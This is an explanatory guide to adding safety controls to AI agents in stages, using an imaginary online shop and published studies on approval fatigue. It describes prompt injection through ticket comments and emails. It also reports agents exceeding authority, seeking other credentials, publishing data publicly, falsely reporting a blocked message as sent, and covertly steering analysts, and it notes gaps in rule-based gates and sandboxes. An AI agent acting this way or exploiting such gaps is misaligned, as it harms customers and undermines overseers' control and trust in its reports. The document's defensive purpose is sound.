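# Adding safety controls to AI agents in stages: which actions to gate first, and what to add later

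## How an AI agent acts and where it can be stopped

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, which are programs that read or change other systems. Companies use agents to write and run code, process invoices, file expense claims and answer customers. A chatbot's mistake produces wrong text, but an agent's can send money to the wrong person or delete a database, so organisations put safety controls between the model and the systems it acts on. Few can install every control at once, and the order in which they add them determines how much harm the agent can do in the meantime and how much ordinary work the controls delay.

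### The agent loop

Unlike a chatbot, an agent works in a loop. It plans, acts, looks at the result, adjusts and repeats until the task is done or it needs a person. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), an essay by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, illustrates this with an expense claim. The agent reads photographed receipts, picks out amounts and vendors, and submits them to the company's expense system. If the system flags a hotel bill as above the nightly cap, the agent may ask whether it should look up the expense policy before it tries again.

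The model carries out none of these steps itself. It produces text, and other software does the rest. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page of developer documentation, sets out the cycle:

1. The application sends the model the task and a list of tools, with the inputs that each tool accepts.
2. The model replies with a final answer or with a structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs.
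3. Software outside the model runs the requested operation.
4. The application adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which chooses the next step.

Each such request is called a tool call. The software that runs the cycle is the harness, which OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes as the layer connecting a model to its instructions, context, tools and execution environment. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026), from United Nations University, which does not sell agents, uses the word in much the same sense. Florida Atlantic University's teaching material *Harnesses & the Agent Loop* puts the basic loop at six lines of code and a real harness at thousands, including the rules for which actions run silently, which need a person's approval and which the harness blocks.

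The useful time for a safety check is between steps 2 and 3. Until outside software runs it, a request to delete an account is only text, and the harness can still drop it. However, some tools, such as Anthropic's web search, run on the model provider's servers, and the customer's application usually sees the request only after the operation has finished. The customer can decide whether to turn on such a tool, but its code normally can't check each call before it runs.

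Take an online shop whose support agent has eight tools:

| Tool | What one call does |
|---|---|
| Read orders | Returns a customer's orders, addresses and payment methods |
| Search help pages | Returns text from the shop's help pages |
| Draft replies | Saves an unsent message in the support ticket |
| Send replies | Delivers a message to the customer |
| Issue refunds | Moves money from the shop to a customer |
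| Change delivery addresses | Redirects a parcel |
| Export customer lists | Writes many customers' details into a file |
| Delete accounts | Removes a customer's account |

Suppose a customer reports that a pair of headphones arrived broken. The agent reads the order, searches the help pages for the returns policy, requests a refund and sends a reply. These are four tool calls, and the last two change something outside the agent.

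### What an instruction in the prompt does

The easiest safeguard to write is a sentence in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness places before the conversation. The shop might write, "Refund only to the original payment method." The model reads this sentence along with the customer's messages and the tool results, which makes it less likely to request a forbidden refund. If it requests one anyway, the refund goes out, because the harness doesn't check the request against the sentence.

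*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) tested almost exactly this rule in a simulated shop. The simulated customer wanted a refund sent to a PayPal account and was instructed to call a refusal unacceptable and threaten a complaint. The system prompt stated the policy, yet even strong models of the time, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, broke it. The researchers then put the rule into Agent-C, their checking system, which looks up the order and allows refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. With this check, the agent refused the PayPal refund and passed the case to a human. Newer models may well break the written rule less often, but whether their remaining bad requests go through would still depend on the check.

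It also doesn't help much if the agent repeats the rule to itself. In a transcript from *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a shop's support agent noted while planning that it should not reveal internal flags to the customer. It then listed them in its reply, including staff concerns about the customer's past refunds.

Anthropic makes the same distinction in the manual for Claude Code, its coding agent, explaining that instructions shape what the model tries to do, while the surrounding program determines which actions are allowed.

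### Why an agent takes a dangerous action

Anthropic lists four reasons in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, its account of a feature that replaces many human approvals with automatic checks.

The agent may be overeager, interpreting the goal correctly but going further than its user would approve in trying to help. In an example from OpenAI, an agent that processes invoices notices that the subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor and amount may both be within the agent's limits, but nobody authorized it to enter into a contract.

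An agent may also be mistaken about what its action will affect. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), a test of agents on office tasks, includes a support desk with two similar-looking customer accounts, and the agent has to act on the right one. With the shop's eight tools, an agent that confused the two could delete the wrong customer's account.

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material the agent reads. An email might tell the agent to ignore its earlier instructions and forward the last ten messages to an outside address. An attack on a shop can look more ordinary, such as a comment on a support ticket, which anyone who can open a ticket can write. In another task from the same benchmark, the user wants only a brief summary of a ticket's status, but the customer has added a comment saying that a staff member had promised a full refund plus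 a discount.

The remaining reason an agent may take a harmful action is that its model is misaligned, meaning it pursues a goal of its own. In a hypothetical example, a support agent that has come to favour a short list of open complaints deletes the accounts of customers who complain. Anthropic's engineers wrote that they did not see models pursuing their own goals in practice. Anthropic later reviewed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. It reported recklessness and biased reasoning, but no goals beyond the assigned task.

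The payment system cannot distinguish these four cases. A refund to the wrong person is the same tool call whether the agent was helpful, confused or deceived, and the engineers block the action in every case. Clearer instructions probably reduce overreach and mistakes, but they are a weaker defence against injected text, because the model receives that text in the same context as the instructions it contradicts.

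### Four controls

Lecture slides from UT Austin reduce permission systems to two questions: what can the agent touch, and when must it ask for permission? Permission profiles and isolation mostly determine the first, and action gates determine the second. Organisations also need audit records, although these control neither.

An action gate is a check that runs after the model has requested a tool call and before the call takes effect. It can prevent a specific harm because it allows the call, refuses it or sends it for a decision. *LedgerAgent* (2026) reproduces an example from a set of simulated retail tasks. A customer returns a $989.70 tablet bought with a gift card and wants the refund on a Mastercard. The agent agrees and requests the refund. The gate, part of the system the paper presents, blocks the call and returns the reason to the model, which can then correct its plan. However,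 the agent has already promised the customer a Mastercard refund, and the gate cannot undo that promise. Whether a gate stops an action also depends on its settings. In September 2026, according to Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans*, Meta's Muse agent accepted a $600 offer for a reviewer's keyboard and gave the buyer his pickup address. The reviewer had set the permission to "Always" and assumed that Muse would still ask him about offers.

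A permission profile is a named set of allowed tools, resources and gates for one role, task or environment. It applies from the start of the work and limits harm by restricting what the agent can attempt. In Claude Code, a rule that denies a whole tool hides it from the model, while a narrower rule leaves the tool visible and blocks only matching calls. The shop could handle delivery questions under a profile that contains only the order reader, the help pages and the drafting tool. The agent then couldn't export the customer list through its tools, even if a comment in a ticket told it to. It could still do anything the profile allows, and it could still make false promises. One task in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* asks for a goodwill credit that no connected tool can issue, and the agent fails if it confirms the credit to the customer anyway.

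An audit record stores who authorised an action, what the agent did, which rule applied and what changed. Software writes it during and after the action. The record doesn't prevent errors by itself, but people need it to find the wrong refunds, reverse them and learn which gate was missing. The harness and the affected systems have to supply the facts, because the agent's own account may be false. In another of the benchmark's tasks, a gateway refuses a support bot's message, and the bot fails if it reports that the message was posted. Even an accurate record can fail to reveal an attack. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* points out that when injected text has led an agent to send data out, the log contains a successful, authorised call.

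Isolation, often called a sandbox, means technical limits on the files, networks, processes and credentials that an agent can reach, enforced outside the model. These limits apply for as long as the agent runs, including during actions that no gate examined. A password that never enters the sandbox cannot leak from it, whatever the cause of the agent's behaviour. OpenAI warns that a harness does not provide isolation by itself. Even a sandbox may cover only some of an agent's tools. According to the University of Vermont's guidance on Claude Code, the built-in sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start, but not the agent's own file-reading tool, which permission rules govern instead. For the shop, isolation can keep the agent away from the payroll server, but it will not stop a wrong refund, because the agent needs the connection that carries refunds to do its job.

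### Fixed rules and model judgement

A gate can decide on a proposed action using either a fixed rule or a reviewer model. A fixed rule is a condition that ordinary code checks, and it always gives the same result for the same data. A reviewer model is a separate AI model call that judges the action in place of a human approver.

*trajectory-judge* (2026) lists eight written rules for a retailer's refund agent. AI judges checked all eight in the paper, but code could check some of them. One rule requires the agent to refund exactly the amount that the eligibility check authorised, which code can check by comparing two numbers. Another requires the agent to look up the order before judging it, which code can check against the list of earlier tool calls. A third rule allows the final reply to claim only what the agent has actually observed, and checking that requires understanding the reply.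 Code can only partly check a fourth rule, that the inputs to a tool call must come from the task or from an earlier result. It can confirm that an order number appeared earlier, but it is harder to determine whether that is the order the customer meant.

Fixed rules fail when the same action can be written in a different way. The Claude Code manual gives the example of a rule that refuses commands beginning with "git push", which uploads code to a shared repository. The rule no longer matches if an option comes between the two words. Fixed rules work better for the shop's refunds than for a software team's commands, provided that the refund tool has separate fields for order, amount and payment method, because there are few ways to disguise a number in a field. The shop doesn't have this advantage with its outgoing replies, which are free text.

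A reviewer model can judge an action in context. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a computing cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The command was well formed, but the agent had only guessed that the job was the user's. A list of forbidden commands would have to ban all deletions to catch that mistake. Judging by context can also lead to errors, both false blocks, which stop harmless actions, and misses, which let dangerous ones through.

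A reviewer model, like an instruction in the prompt, relies on a model's judgement. But if the harness is set to obey the reviewer, a "no" stops the call even when the agent would have proceeded. Some products use reviewers only to advise, and OpenAI says that advisory checks should never be the only protection against effects that must not happen automatically. The shop could therefore enforce a maximum refund with a fixed rule in the payment system and use a reviewer to judge unusual refunds below that limit.

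### Why not install everything?

The full set of controls is a lot of work for a small shop. Someone has to write gates for the tools that change things, define profiles, connect the logs to the tickets and build an isolated environment that still lets the agent reach the order system. Anthropic's engineers call sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. A shop with one developer cannot set up an internal team to study its agents' weaknesses, as several large US banks did after OpenAI models escaped a test environment, according to Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026). OpenAI also cautions that if controls make legitimate work too difficult, people may move to less governed tools.

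If the shop starts with no controls, only a sentence in the prompt can stop a ticket comment from leading the agent to use the refund tool. A sensible middle course is to start by gating a few high-impact actions, meaning those that are hard to reverse, reach beyond the task's own workspace, move money, or change access or production systems.

Having the harness ask a person about every action avoids the work of picking which ones to gate, but it can cause approval fatigue. Claude Code launched with something close to this, requiring approval for file changes, shell commands and network access. Anthropic reports that within weeks, people faced with a stream of mostly harmless requests were paying less attention to each one.

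## Why asking a person about every step fails

Asking a person before every action seems the most cautious way to start, since nothing runs without somebody's consent. The case against it rests on four premises:

1. Most permission prompts, the on-screen requests for approval, concern harmless actions.
2. Approval fatigue sets in, so people pay less attention as harmless prompts repeat.
3. People who aren't paying attention catch few dangerous actions.
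4. Some users get annoyed and turn the prompts off.

In the online shop example, the ticket about broken headphones took four tool calls. A staff member who approved each call would click 400 times for 100 such tickets, half of them just to let the agent read an order or search the help pages.

### Most prompts concern harmless actions

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs most commands inside a sandbox and needs approval only to step outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. The sandbox contained 9,280 of them, and the other 720 would have interrupted a user who approved by hand. A reviewer model checked those 720 instead and blocked seven, so a user would have faced about a hundred prompts for each blocked action. Even if the reviewer missed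 as many bad actions as it caught, a user would still have faced about fifty prompts for each bad action.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported in March. Such a high rate doesn't by itself show that many users click by reflex, though Anthropic takes it as a sign that they do. If one prompt in a hundred is dangerous, a careful user who refuses only dangerous actions approves 99% of prompts, and a user who never reads them approves 100%. The observed 97% is below both, presumably because people also refuse harmless actions they don't want. The rise since March is just as hard to interpret, because users may have grown careless or the agent may have started making better requests.

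Hospitals have argued over the same question for years, because their software warns doctors about risky prescriptions and doctors override most of the warnings. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a review from October 2026, cautions against equating an override with fatigue or unsafe care, since the alert may be a duplicate or the clinician may know of an exception. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports figures that fit this caution, for alerts warning that a patient's genes affect how the body breaks down certain common painkillers. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, and 845 of those overrides concerned patients with an earlier record of such painkillers. In many of those cases, the doctor may have known that the patient tolerated them.

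People may be right to approve most prompts, so a high approval rate doesn't show whether they are reading them. To find out, somebody has to show them a prompt they clearly ought to refuse.

### How many dangerous commands people catch

Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it was harmless because only the displayed text had changed.

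The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Claude Code's auto mode, which leaves the decision to a reviewer model, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, while the testers refused only six that it allowed. That leaves 110 commands that got past both. The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

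The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so a developer whose company's database is at stake might read more carefully than they did. But people who know they are being evaluated may also be more careful than usual. Nobody knows how large either effect was, so 13.6% is a poor estimate of what a particular team would catch.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026, but only those its safety system had already flagged. Of these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleted rows in a production database. The users were working on their own projects, but they had also chosen their own mode, and those with riskier work may prefer to approve by hand. A model also did the grading. The result agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence about what caused the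 difference.

Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it sells the product that performed better, and it published the figures when it announced that auto mode would become the default. An independent experiment found less severe problems with human approval. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people supervise a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and purchases. Yan preregistered the main analyses. In one group, participants approved or refused all 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

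| | Anthropic's testers | Yan's approval group |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,053 paid professional testers | 34 adults from outside the software industry |
| Work | Coding with an agent | Supervising an assistant's everyday errands |
| Prompts in a session | More than 50 in some sessions | 18 |
| Prompts to refuse | One clearly dangerous command | Seven actions outside the task |
| Share refused | 13.6% | 59.6% |

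Several differences could explain the gap. Yan's participants saw a bad request about one time in three, read each action in plain language and finished the session in about eleven minutes. Still, they allowed 40% of the unrequested actions. The one they allowed most often, a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, was approved by 30 of the 34 participants, and many people would consider it harmless. Excluding that call, participants refused about two thirds of the unrequested actions.

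A careful person can do better than the average tester. Anthropic conceded in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. But when *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission prompts, 47.7% said they read the prompts carefully. A third said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default.

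People who are careful in general don't seem much less likely to approve an agent's actions without checking them. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Reading the code can't make up for approving actions without close review, because a command may delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

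Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review. Of this group, 70% often did so for some type of action, compared with 43% of those who reported no incidents or concerns. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more prompts. Surveys can't show cause, but this one gives little reason to expect that a warning email to staff would fix the problem.

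### Whether repetition is the cause

Even people who aren't fatigued can miss a dangerous action because they don't understand the prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports about agents and files, identifies uninformative prompts as a factor in 31 of them. It gives the example of a prompt to run a Python file named setup.py. The command looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains, and showing the prompt less often wouldn't make that clearer.

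The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment points to repetition as a cause, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random which testers saw dangerous prompts early and which saw them late. If it didn't, the people who got through more than 50 prompts may have approved quickly from the start. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and people probably underreport this.

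Research on older warning systems has found that people respond less to a warning when they see it repeatedly, an effect called habituation. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a 2021 review, describes an experiment in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures. Some of that drop is harmless, since a familiar message takes less time to read. The review also reports that people who often see browser warnings about insecure connections pay less attention to them, and that brain imaging showed less activity in visual areas when people saw a warning for the second time.

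People can also become habituated to warnings they have never seen. *When information security depends on font size* cites experiments in which experience with similar-looking notifications had this effect. If an agent uses the same box and the same two buttons to ask to read a file and to ask to delete a customer's account, people may approve the deletion out of habit. Salerno and colleagues review earlier studies of Android app permissions, which found limited attention and comprehension.

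The largest numbers come from hospitals. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a review from December 2025, cites override rates between 49% and 96% for warnings about drug interactions, with a median of 87%. Many of those overrides may be right, as with approvals of agent actions. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a more informative study of nurses in British hospitals. Nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. The data were self-reported at one point in time, and busier wards may have both more alerts and more tired nurses, so this study also doesn't prove that frequent alerts make people less careful.

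People do pay attention to some warnings. In laboratory experiments on mobile payments, *The Impact of Multidimensional Warning Messages on Payment Security Behavior* found that fraud warnings made people take longer to decide, especially about medium-risk payments. Clinicians accepted between 60% and 66% of the genetic painkiller alerts in each year from 2020 to 2024, with no significant change. Those alerts concerned a particular drug and a particular patient, unlike most requests to run a shell command. Repetition probably reduces attention most when the prompts look alike and almost never matter.

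### Users switch the prompts off

A tired user can also stop the prompts from appearing. Claude Code lets users write allow-rules, which let matching commands run without approval. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written such a rule by hand for shell commands in June 2026, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

A narrow rule, such as one that allows a code formatter, is a sensible way to get rid of harmless prompts, but many rules are broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which is barely tighter because a Python script can delete files or start other programs. Anthropic doesn't make clear which users the percentages cover. If they cover all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a broad one. If they cover only users who wrote rules, about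 half did.

Other users skip the rules and turn off the checks. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that bypasses permission prompts, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

OpenAI found the same habits among its own staff and users. Trębacz and colleagues write that frustrated users switch Codex to Full Access mode, which removes the sandbox limits. A "sizable minority" of internal users allowed every command beginning with "python". One settings file always allowed a command that starts Codex with approvals turned off. Trębacz and colleagues also list users who approve commands without fully understanding the consequences, because they are tired or lack expertise.

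These counts show what people did but not why, and annoyance is only one possible motive. Someone who runs an agent in a disposable environment loses little by skipping the prompts, and an overnight job can't wait for a person who is asleep. But users also complain about the interruptions. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that clicking something every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster. Auto-approval played a part in 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. The paper describes users who accept the risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

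When people turn off approval prompts that annoy them, they usually turn off others too. For example, a developer tired of approving harmless Python scripts might allow all Python scripts, which would let a script that wipes a database run without approval.

### Asking rarely and at a meaningful point

Users who approve nearly every individual command can be more demanding when asked to approve a plan. Claude Code can present a plan before it starts work, and Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts.

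People who reject that many plans must be reading them, so the 39% is evidence of attention. It doesn't show how often they catch dangerous steps, because Anthropic didn't report a test with such a step hidden inside a plan. A developer may turn down a plan because it is clumsy, or because seeing it written out made her realise she wanted something else.

Still, a plan gets more attention for good reasons. Users review it once, before the work starts, and they know better than anyone what they want. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they interrupt an agent, 65% said it had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, 51% said it had changed more than they requested, and only 34% said it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Asked when the agent should stop and check with them, 65% chose changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% chose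 ambiguous instructions.

Having something concrete to inspect also seems to help. In the same survey, developers who looked at diffs (line-by-line records of changes) were less likely to approve destructive commands or changes to production settings without close review. These developers may be more careful in general, but the general measure of careful code review was not linked to fewer such approvals.

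Hospitals have tried showing staff fewer alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a large academic medical centre whose new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission. A later review classed 92% of them as clinically insignificant, leaving about four per admission that mattered. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it with more selective criteria. Alerts fell by 75% and staff acceptance improved, though the account gives no figure for the improvement.

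Cutting the number of prompts is not enough by itself, however. In another group of Yan's experiment, a model approved eight of the 18 actions automatically and left ten for the participants, including all seven that went beyond the task. These 44 people refused 53.9% of those seven actions, no better than the 59.6% in the group that judged all 18. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so removing eight may have relieved little fatigue. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that people become strict as soon as the harmless prompts are removed.

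A person can also answer a meaningful question poorly if the agent argues for a particular answer. Anthropic's researchers gave 50 analysts a version of Claude Code with secret instructions to favour one of two reasonable options, chosen at random, in each of four decisions. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that the analysts chose the favoured option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected without any influence. When the agent argued against a preference that an analyst had already stated, the analyst switched in 60% of cases. Following the agent wasn't a mistake here because both options were defensible, but it would be if the agent argued for a dangerous action.

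The shop's approval requests should therefore describe each action in plain language. A staff member can judge "refund $80 to the card that paid for this order" much more easily than a raw tool call. The request should take the amount, card and order from the payment system, so that staff see more than the agent's explanation of why the refund is a good idea.

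## Which actions to gate first

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance from six cyber agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to CyberScoop, the agencies want the system's designers, not the agent, to decide which actions to gate. That makes sense, because an agent that has confused two customers' accounts will probably also classify deleting one of them as harmless.

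### Six tests for a high-impact action

Six questions help to pick out the actions that can do serious harm:

1. Is it hard to undo? An agent that books a meeting at the wrong time can rebook it, but it can't take back an email to an outsider. Both examples come from IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's media and technology regulator.
2. Does it reach outside the task's own workspace? Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project without review, because developers can check those edits in the version history. Changes to files elsewhere go to the reviewer model.
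3. Does it affect people who didn't ask for it? An AI assistant that was booking gym classes removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse the change, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026).
4. Does it change who has access, or what people can see of the agent's work? Somebody at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and it tried to assign a role with full control of the cloud account.
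5. Does it commit money or create a legal obligation? Payments, sales and contracts all do.
6. Would a mistake be hard to notice? Copying a customer list leaves the original unchanged, so nobody misses anything.

The tests overlap, since a mistake that is hard to notice is often hard to undo. The shop can correct a wrong delivery address in seconds, but only if someone notices it before the parcel leaves the warehouse.

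Anthropic combined some of these tests into one scale when it graded harm in real Claude Code sessions. A reversible change inside the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file, scored 0. Deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10.

All six tests concern how bad a mistake would be. IMDA separately lists factors that make a mistake more likely, such as complicated tasks, more freedom for the agent and exposure to untrusted text. These factors are much the same for all of the shop agent's tools, since every task starts with a ticket that an outsider wrote. The shop can therefore start by ranking its tools only by how bad a mistake with each one would be.

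IMDA also describes how Dayos, which sells an automation platform, took a similar approach, scoring each type of internal IT request on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60% of tickets by itself, with biweekly audits of a sample. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer has to approve. The agent isn't allowed to handle the remaining 10%, which include production deployments and security changes. The case study shows that such a ranking is workable, but it gives the savings in licence fees and no error rates, so readers can't tell from it whether the ranking is safe.

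Dayos's decision to include password resets in the automated 60% because they are reversible looks doubtful. A reset gives control of an account to whoever asked for it, and if that was an impostor, a later audit can't undo the disclosure of anything they read in the meantime. Under the test about changing access, password resets would belong in a stricter group.

### How much harm remains possible

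Scoring actions one at a time doesn't show how much harm an agent can do in total. OpenAI proposes three measures for this. The reachable surface is everything the agent could read, use or do, and everywhere it could send information. The effective blast radius is the harm that remains possible with all enforced controls in place. The maximum completed effect is the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision.

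Suppose the shop's only safeguard is a sentence in the prompt. The reachable surface covers every customer's orders and all eight tools, and the blast radius is just as large because no control is enforced. The maximum completed effect is worse than one deleted account, since the agent works in a loop and could delete one account after another.

If a staff member has to approve each deletion, the agent can't complete one by itself, so the blast radius and the maximum completed effect shrink. The reachable surface stays the same because the deletion tool is still available to the agent.

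OpenAI applies these measures to an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Requiring approval before a reply goes out limits what the agent can send. But the agent has already read sensitive records by then, and the data could still leave by another permitted route. The shop therefore has to check what the agent can still do after a gate is added, as well as what the gate stops.

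### What the published lists have in common

Several organisations have published lists of actions that need a check. Claude Code's auto mode came with more than twenty default block rules, which Anthropic sorts into four groups:

- Destroy or exfiltrate: causing irreversible loss or sending internal data outside, for example by mass-deleting cloud storage or overwriting the shared history of a codebase.
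- Degrade security posture: making a system harder to monitor or defend, for example by disabling logs or changing the agent's own permissions.
- Cross trust boundaries: acting on things the agent has no reason to trust, for example by running code from an outside repository or searching stored credentials for one that works.
- Bypass review or affect others: skipping safeguards on shared systems, for example by deploying to production or changing jobs that the agent didn't create.

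OpenAI gives a shorter list, naming production changes, the movement of sensitive data, and material external or financial actions as consequential boundaries. For each one, it asks organisations to define an enforced limit, the approval required and a way to recover. Its checklist for security chiefs also calls for an independent check before an agent sends funds, changes records or contacts customers.

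The six agencies recommend human approval "where the cost of error is high". Cybersecurity Dive quotes their examples, which are system resets, network egress (sending data out of the network) and deletion of critical records. IMDA's examples are deleting a database and making a payment above a set amount.

| Kind of action | Anthropic | OpenAI | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | IMDA |
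|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying important data | Block rule | Check before changing records | Example for approval | Example for approval |
| Sending data outside | Block rule | Consequential boundary | Example for approval | Factor that raises impact |
| Moving money | Not in the four groups | Consequential boundary | Appears in a risk scenario | Example for approval |
| Changing access or oversight | Block rule | Failure to test for | Ban on agents changing their own privileges | Off limits in the Dayos case |
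| Changing production or shared systems | Block rule | Consequential boundary | System resets need approval | Off limits in the Dayos case |

Destroying data is the only kind of action for which all four lists recommend a check beforehand. The other four kinds appear in most of the lists, and the gaps are mostly because the lists were written for different agents. For example, Anthropic wrote its rules for a coding agent, which rarely makes payments.

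This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. IMDA revised its framework with feedback from more than 60 companies and cites both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the lists aren't independent. None of the four organisations reports an experiment in which gating these kinds of action worked better than gating others. Still, the list is a reasonable place for a newcomer to start, and they can shorten it further by crossing out the kinds of action their agent's tools can't perform. For the shop's agent, that includes deploying software.

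### Scoring the shop's eight tools

In the table below, 0 means no, 1 means sometimes and 2 means yes. Each score is for a plausible mistake, such as acting on the wrong customer's record, with the support ticket counted as the agent's workspace. The scores are judgements about an imaginary shop, and someone else's totals could reasonably differ by a point or two.

| Tool | Hard to undo | Reaches outside the ticket | Affects someone else | Changes access or oversight | Commits money or creates an obligation | Hard to notice | Total |
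|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete accounts | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Export customer lists | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Issue refunds | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Change delivery addresses | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Send replies | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Read orders | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Search help pages | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Draft replies | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

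The shop should gate the first four tools, but it doesn't need a person to approve every call:

- A staff member approves every account deletion. Few tickets call for one, so this costs little time.
- The gate refuses every export of the customer list, because no single ticket needs it.
- A fixed rule allows refunds only to the original payment method and only up to the amount paid. A staff member approves refunds above $100. The rule also limits the daily total, since the agent could otherwise issue nine refunds of $100 without anyone looking.
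- The gate holds a change of address until the customer confirms it through contact details that were already on the account. Staff don't have to do anything.

Sending replies has the same total as refunds and address changes, and would need a check under OpenAI's checklist. One reason to leave it ungated is that nearly every ticket ends in a reply, so approving them all would bring back approval fatigue. Another is that the tool delivers only to the customer on the ticket, so the agent can't send data to an arbitrary address. The shop still accepts a real risk, because the agent can promise a refund that nobody will pay or reveal an internal note. A shop with ten tickets a day should probably approve each reply.

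The agent can read orders without a gate because it can't help anyone otherwise, and the data does little harm until it leaves the shop. It can also search help pages and save drafts without a gate, since neither action changes anything important.

### When the type of action isn't enough

The table scores whole tools, but the same tool can be harmless in one call and dangerous in the next.

Reading a secret is a difficult case because it changes nothing but can't be undone. In one incident from Anthropic's log, an agent hit an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. Auto mode is designed to block this because the tokens might belong to a different task. But the standard rules let ordinary file reads run without review because they can't modify anything, so opening a password file with the file-reading tool may never trigger the reviewer model.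 A team that keeps secrets among its project files should either add a separate rule against reading them or move them out of the agent's reach.

With a code push, the destination matters most, because code that is routinely sent to the team's private repository would be leaked if sent to a public one. Auto mode now checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted before the push runs. In another of Anthropic's incidents, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude then tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. A gate on all uploads would also have stopped the harmless attempt to use the internal drive.

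It makes sense to let the agent draft messages freely and to put any check on sending them, because a draft stays inside the business, where a person can correct it. This only works if drafting and sending are separate tools. If one tool writes and sends in a single call, no one can read the message before it goes out.

Sometimes it's unclear whether the user has authorised an action. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a codebase). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Auto mode's reviewer treats anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so a vague request to tidy up doesn't cover an irreversible deletion on a shared server.

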